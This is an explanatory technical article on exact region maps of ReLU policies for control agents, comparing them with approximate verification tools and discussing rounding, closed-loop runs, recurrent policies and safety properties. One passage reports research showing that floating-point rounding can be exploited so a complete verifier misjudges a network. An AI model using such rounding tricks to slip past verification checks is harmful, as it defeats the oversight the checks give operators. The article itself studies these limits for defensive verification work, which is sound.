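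Halving the output weights of every layer makes the first fold reach only 0.5, the point where the second neuron of the next layer would begin to switch on. That neuron stays off, as do its counterparts in all later layers, so the network has two pieces however deep it is. The exponential count depends on every layer stretching its output far enough for the next one to fold it, and training doesn't usually produce weights that do this.

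Engineers may not be able to find out in advance how large a map will be. Stargalla and his co-authors proved that even approximating the number of regions of a network with two or more hidden layers is intractable in the worst case.

### How many regions trained policies have

In networks with random weights, the average number of regions is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth (a result by Hanin and Rolnick, summarised by Cohan and colleagues). In experiments, this limit continued to hold during training. For the two-input network in the table, the limit is 64² = 4,096 regions, compared with a worst case of 279,841. With ten inputs, this simple form of the limit gives about 10¹⁸, which is above the worst case in the table, so it doesn't help.

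Cohan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks with 32 to 192 neurons, in one to four hidden layers, to control four simulated robots. They then joined each observed state to the next with a straight line and computed every region boundary the line crossed.

For the running robot, the number of boundary crossings along the finished policy's path rose by only about 50% during training. The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, with slightly more in deeper networks. Straight lines through the whole input space crossed about one boundary per neuron, both before and after training, so a policy with 192 neurons would divide such a line into roughly 193 pieces.

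An exact map, however, has to cover the whole space, and the running robot has 17 inputs. One of the networks has a single hidden layer of 192 neurons, for which the one-layer formula gives about 10²⁴ regions. This is the actual number, not just an upper limit, unless some of the boundaries are parallel or meet in some other special way. A box of permitted inputs contains fewer regions because some boundaries cross outside it, but the number would have to fall by a factor of 10¹⁵ to leave a billion.

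For two hidden layers of 96 neurons each, the worst case is about 10³⁷ regions. If depth makes as little difference as Hanin and Rolnick found, the true number should be much closer to 10²⁴. So a trained policy can have many orders of magnitude fewer regions than the worst case and still have far too many to map.

Cohan and colleagues found no sign that the network is simpler, and so quicker to map, in places the agent never visits. When the robot acted at random, the boundaries along its path were about as dense as those along the trained policy's own path. Nearly all the computation for a map for such a robot would therefore go on regions that the agent never enters. The Oldenburg group most wants to examine these regions, so leaving them out to save time would defeat the purpose of the map.

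Cohan and colleagues also trained new networks of the same shapes to copy the finished policies, and the copies crossed markedly fewer boundaries. They suggest that the original policies may have accumulated boundaries while exploring, but the difference could also come from the copies' different random starting weights. An engineer might be able to make a policy easier to map by training a copy and using it in place of the original. The copy could have new faults, but they would appear in the map.

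### Measured costs of conversion

Logemann reports that NN2EQCDT can "drastically compress a small policy model". The tree was small enough to plot, and he could trace each of the agent's actions back to the observations that lead to it. The solar inverter's map is an extreme case, with only two regions. These results show that pruning works on small policies, but they don't show how the method scales to larger networks.

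A solver must also check each region at least once. At a thousand checks a second, a million regions would take about 17 minutes. The 1.2 × 10¹⁶ regions in the last row of the table would take more than 300,000 years.

Chang and colleagues converted each of their controllers for the car in the valley and for cart-pole in less than a minute. The trees for cart-pole grew faster with network size, which they attribute to cart-pole having four inputs while the car has two.

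The conversion was meant to speed up verification of the closed loop. The most direct method gives the solver one formula with a separate copy of the controller for every time step. Even for a car controller with one hidden neuron, whose tree has three leaves, verifying more than 38 steps this way took over 60,000 seconds (about 17 hours). Replacing the network with the tree let the solver reach 64 steps within the same limit. For cart-pole, the solver could not verify either version beyond ten steps in that time.

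They therefore switched to a method that advances one or two steps at a time and encloses the states the system can reach in a box. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network for the car over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole over 25 steps. The advantage was greater for networks with more layers. A solver that works with the network has to consider the on/off states of its neurons again at every step, whereas the tree only has to be built once and already lists the combinations that can occur.

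This is a good argument for exact trees on small problems, but not against bounds. The fastest results combine an exact controller with boxes, which are sound but approximate bounds on where the system can go and can become looser with every step. Chang and colleagues also used their own solver for both versions and leave more extensive comparisons with the leading verification tools to future work.

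Monke and colleagues report that RENTT scales much better. On three small classification data sets, doubling the number of hidden neurons multiplied its running time by about 2.5 to 3. The fitted curve for an older exact algorithm by Nguyen and colleagues implies a factor of about half a million. Monke and colleagues estimate that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons.

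But RENTT builds branches only for on/off patterns that occur in the data, so its tree can't have more leaves than there are data points. For Iris, one of the three data sets, which describes 150 flowers, the tree has at most 150 leaves however many neurons the network has. The running times therefore show how long it takes to describe the network exactly on a data set, and can't be used to estimate how long it would take to map all permitted inputs. Monke and colleagues also expect difficulties with more complex networks and data, such as images.

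### Exact enumeration against ninety per cent coverage

The survey by Marzari and colleagues directly compares exact and approximate methods for finding unsafe inputs. The first four rows of the table are for VCAS, the vertical collision avoidance task, and the last three are for Dubin's rejoin, in which one aircraft has to join another in formation. Coverage is the share of the unsafe preimage that the method found.

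| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, exact enumeration took an hour and three quarters. PREMAP, which computes guaranteed bounds, was about 500 times faster, and RF-ProVe, which relies on random samples, was about 21,000 times faster. The slower exact method is still practical for an aircraft manufacturer, who has to run it only once for each version of the network. But the networks for this task are tiny, and those in the earlier study of vertical advice had only 21 hidden neurons each.

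The survey gives no exact result for any other task and concludes that exact enumeration doesn't scale to larger networks. On cart-pole and a moon-landing task, the approximate methods covered 75% to 77% of the unsafe preimage in 2 to 90 seconds.

The approximate coverage figures mostly lie just above 75% or 90%, which suggests that the programs stopped at a preset target. If so, the comparison doesn't show how long PREMAP would have taken to reach 99.99%. Some of the difference may also be due to the quality of the programs, because the exact results come from a method published in 2020.

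For yes-or-no questions, the survey finds that many tools take similar times on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. On reinforcement learning policies, tools that propagate bounds become faster than the exact solvers as the number of properties grows.

### What the missing tenth may contain

For someone looking for rare harm, the value of 90% coverage depends on where the missing tenth is, and the percentage doesn't reveal this.

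The missing part may lie around the edges of regions the program has already found. Suppose a harmful region is a ten-dimensional box, and the program finds a box inside it that is 1% shorter along each side. The inner box has 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the volume. An engineer who saw it would know almost exactly where the danger was, and a small safety margin would cover the rest.

The uncovered part may also consist of whole regions that the program never found. Suppose the example network had a second fault and disconnected the generator at every reading above 0.99. The unsafe preimage would then make up 1.05% of the inputs, with 1% from the new fault and 0.05% from the old dip. A program that found only the new fault would cover 95% of the preimage. If the readings are spread evenly, a few hundred random tests would probably have found that fault too. The program would have missed the dip,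 which was the reason for using something better than random tests.

This second case is a serious possibility because coverage measures volume, and a program that works on the largest gaps first, as PREMAP does, tends to leave the smallest regions uncovered.

Most of PREMAP's speed therefore comes from a concession that someone looking for rare harm can't simply accept. If she asks for an inner bound on the safe inputs, which can't contain a harmful region, she has to refine the bounds on the remaining inputs until she has classified them all or found a violation. She would need to compare the time this takes with the 6,352 seconds, but the survey's table doesn't include that time.

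### Present limits

The number of inputs is the most important limit on exact maps and the hardest to get around, because an engineer can often train a smaller network but can't leave out a sensor the agent needs. Policies that read camera images have thousands of inputs. If a network has at least as many inputs as neurons in its first layer, every on/off pattern of that layer can occur, unless the weights are specially arranged or the permitted inputs rule out some patterns. A first layer of 100 neurons would then have about 10³⁰ patterns.

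An exact map can become too large to store before it becomes too slow to compute. A formula with ten inputs and one output has eleven coefficients, which take up 88 bytes at the usual eight bytes each. With the maximum of 1.2 × 10¹⁶ regions, the formulas alone would fill about a billion gigabytes. Marzari and colleagues report that exact enumeration often breaks the unsafe preimage into so many pieces that it exhausts memory, and that the pieces are hard to interpret even when they fit.

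Agents that remember earlier observations are even harder to map. A recurrent policy carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. A map of one decision would have to treat each of those numbers as another input, so a policy with 10 ordinary inputs and 20 hidden-state numbers would have 30 inputs in total. Many hidden states can never arise from a real sequence of observations. An engineer who includes these impossible states may find violations that could never happen, but Marzari and colleagues point out that working out which hidden states are possible is itself a hard problem.

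Attention layers, the central component of the transformers behind today's language models, have no exact map of the kind used for ReLU policies, whatever their size. An attention layer scores how relevant each part of the input is to each other part by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input. It then turns the scores into weights with softmax, a function built from exponentials. A product of two varying quantities traces a curve, and so does an exponential, so no finite list of affine formulas can equal the layer.

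Sound bounds are still possible, because a program can enclose a curve between straight lines just as it encloses an undecided ReLU. The survey's overview of tools lists one for transformers, which gives sound but incomplete results on robustness to small input changes. The survey classes it as not ready for reinforcement learning policies.

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so another kind of exact map is possible in principle. Someone could run the model on every possible sequence up to a given length and record the results. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for ten-token sequences would have about 10⁴⁷ rows. Agents built on language models routinely read thousands of tokens before they act, and the models have billions of weights. By contrast, the policies that researchers have mapped exactly have at most a few dozen inputs and a few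 hundred neurons.

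## What an exact map of the network does not settle about the agent

For a small enough policy, an engineer can obtain the complete exact map, which gives the network's output at every permitted input. But an operator cannot determine what the agent will do to the grid from the map alone, because the network is only part of the agent. The program that runs the network rounds numbers, other equipment alters the network's outputs, and each action influences the next observation. Someone also has to decide which outputs are harmful.

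### Rounding

The map is exact over the real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after almost every operation, so the deployed network computes a slightly different function. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this the implementation gap and notes that most publications on verification tacitly assume that a guarantee for the ideal network also holds for the deployed one.

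In single precision, the 32-bit format that common machine-learning libraries use by default, rounding changes the output of the example network by less than 0.001. Half precision, a 16-bit format that saves memory, can change it much more. At a reading of about 0.9873, the map gives an output of 1. Once the program has rounded the three switching points to half precision, the neurons contribute −1148.4375, 2292.96875 and −1144.53125, which sum to zero. But half precision can't store these numbers exactly, so the program rounds them to −1148, 2292 and −1145. If it starts with the bias of 1 and adds them in this order, the output is 0 and the generator stays connected. If it adds 1 and 2292 first, the sum of 2293 rounds back to 2292 and the final output is −1. The network then disconnects the generator, even though the reading is far from the harmful region on the map.

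The engineer may not know which order the program uses. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), file formats for exchanging networks, such as ONNX, don't contain enough detail about the implementation.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared several standard ways of running the same trained image classifiers. With each one, they found images that the network misclassified even though a complete verifier had ruled out such errors. They also found that tiny input changes made the output fluctuate irregularly even when no neuron switched on or off, so the computed function is not quite linear even inside a single linear region. Zombori and colleagues (2021) add, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, that a dishonest supplier could exploit rounding to make a complete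 verifier misjudge a network.

An engineer can account for rounding by calculating how large the error could be and adding a margin of that size. If the computed output is always within 0.001 of the map, she searches the map for outputs below 0.001 instead of below 0. In single precision, the margin needed for the example network widens the harmful region by only 0.00000025 on each side.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applies this idea to certificates that a classifier's answer will survive small changes to its input. The method bounds the rounding error over the whole neighbourhood of an input and takes milliseconds per input. Murray also searched for wrong certificates from a program that ignores rounding in the network. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, at the usual neighbourhood sizes, the search found none among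 the test images, though it could have missed some. In single precision, it found wrong certificates only for neighbourhoods of about two millionths or less, but in half precision it found them for neighbourhoods thousands of times larger.

Rounding is therefore a minor problem for an honestly trained network in single precision. It matters more if someone compresses the network to save memory, or if the network comes from a supplier the operator distrusts. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as another solution, since these avoid floating-point arithmetic.

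### Between the network and the grid

An exact map of the solar inverter agent's network may give little information about how much power reaches the grid. Logemann and Veith apply tanh, scaling and clipping to the network's output, and the inverter then adjusts the result to what it can deliver at that moment. The agent's ten inputs don't include that limit. Throughout the plotted day and a half, the agent requests about 1.87 megawatts of active power, even at midnight, when a solar plant without a battery can't supply it.

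The later steps can also shrink differences that look large on the map. The tanh of 5 is 0.9999 and the tanh of 10 is almost exactly 1, so two regions with outputs of 5 and 10 lead to nearly the same setting. The neighbourhood graph compares the formulas before tanh, so it could mark an abrupt change that never affects the grid.

For policies that choose among a few actions, the surrounding program may replace the chosen action. Vinzent and colleagues describe a popular trick in planning that lets the policy select only from the actions possible in the current state. A map that records only the highest-scoring action is then wrong wherever that action is impossible. An engineer with a map of all the scores can still work out what the agent will do if she knows which actions are possible.

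She can close most of this gap by making the equipment part of the function she maps. Clipping a number u to the range from p to q, for example, takes just two ReLUs:

clip(u) = p + r(u − p) − r(u − q).

She can therefore add it to the network as an extra layer, with the available solar power as an eleventh input. This makes the map larger and requires her to know how the equipment works, but it is possible in principle.

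### From one decision to a whole run

*One-step verification* asks whether a policy can choose an unsafe action at a given observation. An exact map can answer any question of this kind. *Closed-loop verification* asks whether the agent and its environment together can ever reach an unsafe state. Marzari and colleagues write the requirement as

sₜ ∉ S_unsafe, for every starting state s₀ in X₀ and every t ≥ 0,

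where sₜ is the state after t steps and X₀ is the set of permitted starting states. Answering this takes a model of how the environment responds to each action, which the network's weights don't contain.

If staying connected raises the example network's reading by 0.0003 at each step, the reading can't skip the harmful region, which is 0.0005 wide. A run that starts at 0.6 reaches 0.7005 after 335 steps, and the agent disconnects the generator. If the reading rises by 0.001 per step instead, a run from 0.6 passes from 0.700 to 0.701 and misses the region, but a run from 0.6005 hits it. With these larger steps, half of all starting points below the region lead into it, although it makes up only 0.05% of the inputs. The agent gets there through its own earlier decisions to stay connected, each of which was correct on its own.

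Harm can also build up when the map contains no harmful region. Suppose the repaired network outputs 1 everywhere, and readings above 0.95 damage the generator. Every decision obeys the rule that the generator should stay connected, but the reading rises by 0.001 per step, so a run that starts at 0.6 passes 0.95 after about 350 steps. The fault lies partly in the rule, which was written for single decisions.

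*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that closed-loop verification found unsafe behaviour in a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The method works backwards from unsafe states to find earlier states that lead to them. In one run listed in the paper, the system uses at least four different networks between steps 60 and 71, as its advice changes from a weak right turn to a strong one. The previous advice helps determine which network is used next. Even an exact map of every network would leave out the rule for switching between them.

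Closed-loop methods that enclose the reachable states in a box at each step produce looser boxes as the run goes on. If a system only rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, the true set of states never grows, but a box drawn around a rotated square has sides 1.41 times as long as the square's. After 20 steps, the box is 1,024 times as wide as it was at the start. An exact map of the policy doesn't help with this, because the excess comes from the boxes.

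Vinzent and colleagues point out that one could work out the transitions between all their groups of states, giving something like an exact map for whole runs, and then use it to answer any safety question about the policy. They compute only the part that the starting states can reach, because this restriction proved crucial to making the method practical.

An engineer can sometimes avoid following runs by finding an *invariant set*, a set of states that the agent never leaves once inside. Suppose the next reading is 0.05 + 0.9x whenever the generator is connected. For any reading x between 0.3 and 0.7, the example network keeps the generator connected, and the next reading is between 0.32 and 0.68. That range lies inside the original interval, so the same argument applies to every later step. This single check proves that a run starting in the interval never enters the harmful region.

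The proof used only the first row of the exact map, and a sound bound on the same inputs would also have been enough. For more complicated systems, control theorists use *barrier functions* to describe such sets. Marzari and colleagues warn that engineers often have to learn these functions from data and then verify them.

All these proofs depend on the model of the environment, and a power grid is difficult to model because other participants also react to it. Logemann and Veith concede that guarantees for a control agent over a longer period are not easy to give. The difficulty of modelling the environment leaves a bigger gap than rounding or the inverter's limits, because work on the network cannot close it.

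### Policies with memory

The action of a recurrent policy also depends on its hidden state, so an engineer needs to know which hidden states can actually occur.

Suppose a controller remembers only the previous reading, and readings never change by more than 0.01 per step. About 2% of all pairs of current and previous readings can then occur. If the controller misbehaves only when the reading drops from above 0.9 to below 0.3, the harmful region covers 3% of all pairs, but the agent never enters it. If it misbehaves only when the reading is between 0.4 and 0.5 and has changed by at most 0.01, the harmful region covers 0.2% of all pairs, but 10% of those that can occur.

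Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to count violations only among possible hidden states. They prove that an exact calculation is #P-hard, so their method, RNN-ProVe, makes an estimate:

1. During training, the program records which hidden states occur together with each state of the environment.
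2. A classifier learns from these records to recognise which hidden states are possible in a given state.
3. The program draws random hidden states, discards those that the classifier considers impossible, and runs the policy with the rest. The estimate is the share of these on which the policy breaks a rule.

The test used agents that move around a grid with obstacles, where a violation is an action that leads to a collision. The table compares the violation rate over all hidden states with the rate over those the classifier accepted. The last column gives the result of a much slower method that uses the same classifier but doesn't rely on samples.

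| Grid | All hidden states | Accepted hidden states | Slower method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.43% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 13.01% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% | no result after 45 minutes |

On the smallest grid, counting impossible hidden states would make the policy look about 17 times worse than it is. Marzari and Marchesini also determined the possible hidden states exactly for this grid. The slower method then gave 1.44%, so the classifier was evidently good enough. RNN-ProVe took less than a tenth of a second on every grid.

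The sampling estimate is less suitable for finding rare harm. On the largest grid, its stated margin of error is 2.61 percentage points, more than three times the estimate. Reducing the sampling error to one in a million would take about three trillion accepted samples. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations require very large samples.

Even the stated margin seems too optimistic. On the largest grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of its validation cases and accepted about one in eight candidate hidden states. If its error rate was the same on the candidates, and every error was accepting an impossible state, then 13% of the accepted states would be impossible. The margin therefore holds only if the errors are not concentrated among the accepted states.

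The classifier also learns only from histories that came up in training, so it may discard other histories that are possible. The Oldenburg group raises the same objection to surrogates. An exact map isn't available for these experiments because their recurrent layers multiply varying quantities together and use curved functions.

### Saying what counts as harmful

An exact map lists the network's outputs but doesn't mark which are harmful. An engineer needs a written safety property to identify those. Marzari and colleagues describe VNN-LIB, a standard language in which the engineer writes the permitted inputs and the condition on the outputs as linear inequalities. For the robot with an obstacle straight ahead, the condition is that "left" or "right" must score higher than "forward".

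Even a complete verifier will not find harm that the specified property does not cover. Suppose an inverter switches between two permitted settings every 15 minutes, and the switching gradually wears out other equipment on the grid. Each setting satisfies the property, so the verifier correctly reports no violation. A property can also be too strict. The engineers of the aircraft networks defined some behaviour as unsafe and later decided it was acceptable.

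Engineers often describe whole runs in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". For example, a rule might require that whenever the voltage is above 1.1, it must return to 1.1 or below within the next four steps. This limits the length of each period of high voltage, but not the total time the voltage is high. A voltage that repeatedly stays above 1.1 for four steps and then dips for one satisfies the rule, even though it is too high 80% of the time.

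People who write such rules may not notice what the rules permit. *STL* (2023) reports that current evidence from tests with human participants does not show temporal logic to be inherently easy to interpret. The formal methods experts who took part were overconfident about how easy it is. Proving that a policy satisfies a rule is of limited use if the engineer has misunderstood the rule, whether the proof comes from an exact map, a sound bound or a complete verifier.

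### Looking for the unexpected in a large map

The Oldenburg group hopes to find unknown unknowns in an exact map, but somebody has to be able to read the map, and a large one can be harder to read than the weights. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output has 1,441 weights and biases. A map of this network with only a thousand regions would contain 11,000 coefficients in its formulas, plus the inequalities that define each region. At one minute per region, an engineer would need about eight working years to read a map with a million regions.

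The summaries that Monke and colleagues compute are much shorter, and can also cover a single decision or part of the input space. In the second region of the example network, such a summary would show that the output depends very strongly on the reading, but not that the output becomes negative, because the summary describes the slope of the formula and not its value.

Engineers can also search a map for anything unusual. The neighbourhood graph highlights borders between very different formulas, but a ReLU network's output can't jump at a border. The example network's fall from 1 to −1 happens entirely inside its second region. An engineer would find this fall by listing the regions with the steepest slopes, even without knowing which outputs are harmful. The list would miss a fault that builds up gradually, and it would include steep slopes that are there for a good reason, such as a fast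 response to a short circuit.

Comparing the agent with a conventional controller the engineer trusts is probably more useful. She can find every input at which the two choose different actions. If the conventional controller always keeps the generator connected, these inputs are exactly the harmful region in the example network, and nobody needs to suspect the fault in advance. For a larger network, a complete verifier can search for such differences without storing a map.

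The comparison is harder to use for the kind of agent the Oldenburg group wants to build, one that discovers strategies nobody has thought of. Such an agent will differ from the conventional controller in many situations, and in some of them the agent will be right. An exact map can list every difference, but the engineer still has to work out what each one would do to the grid.
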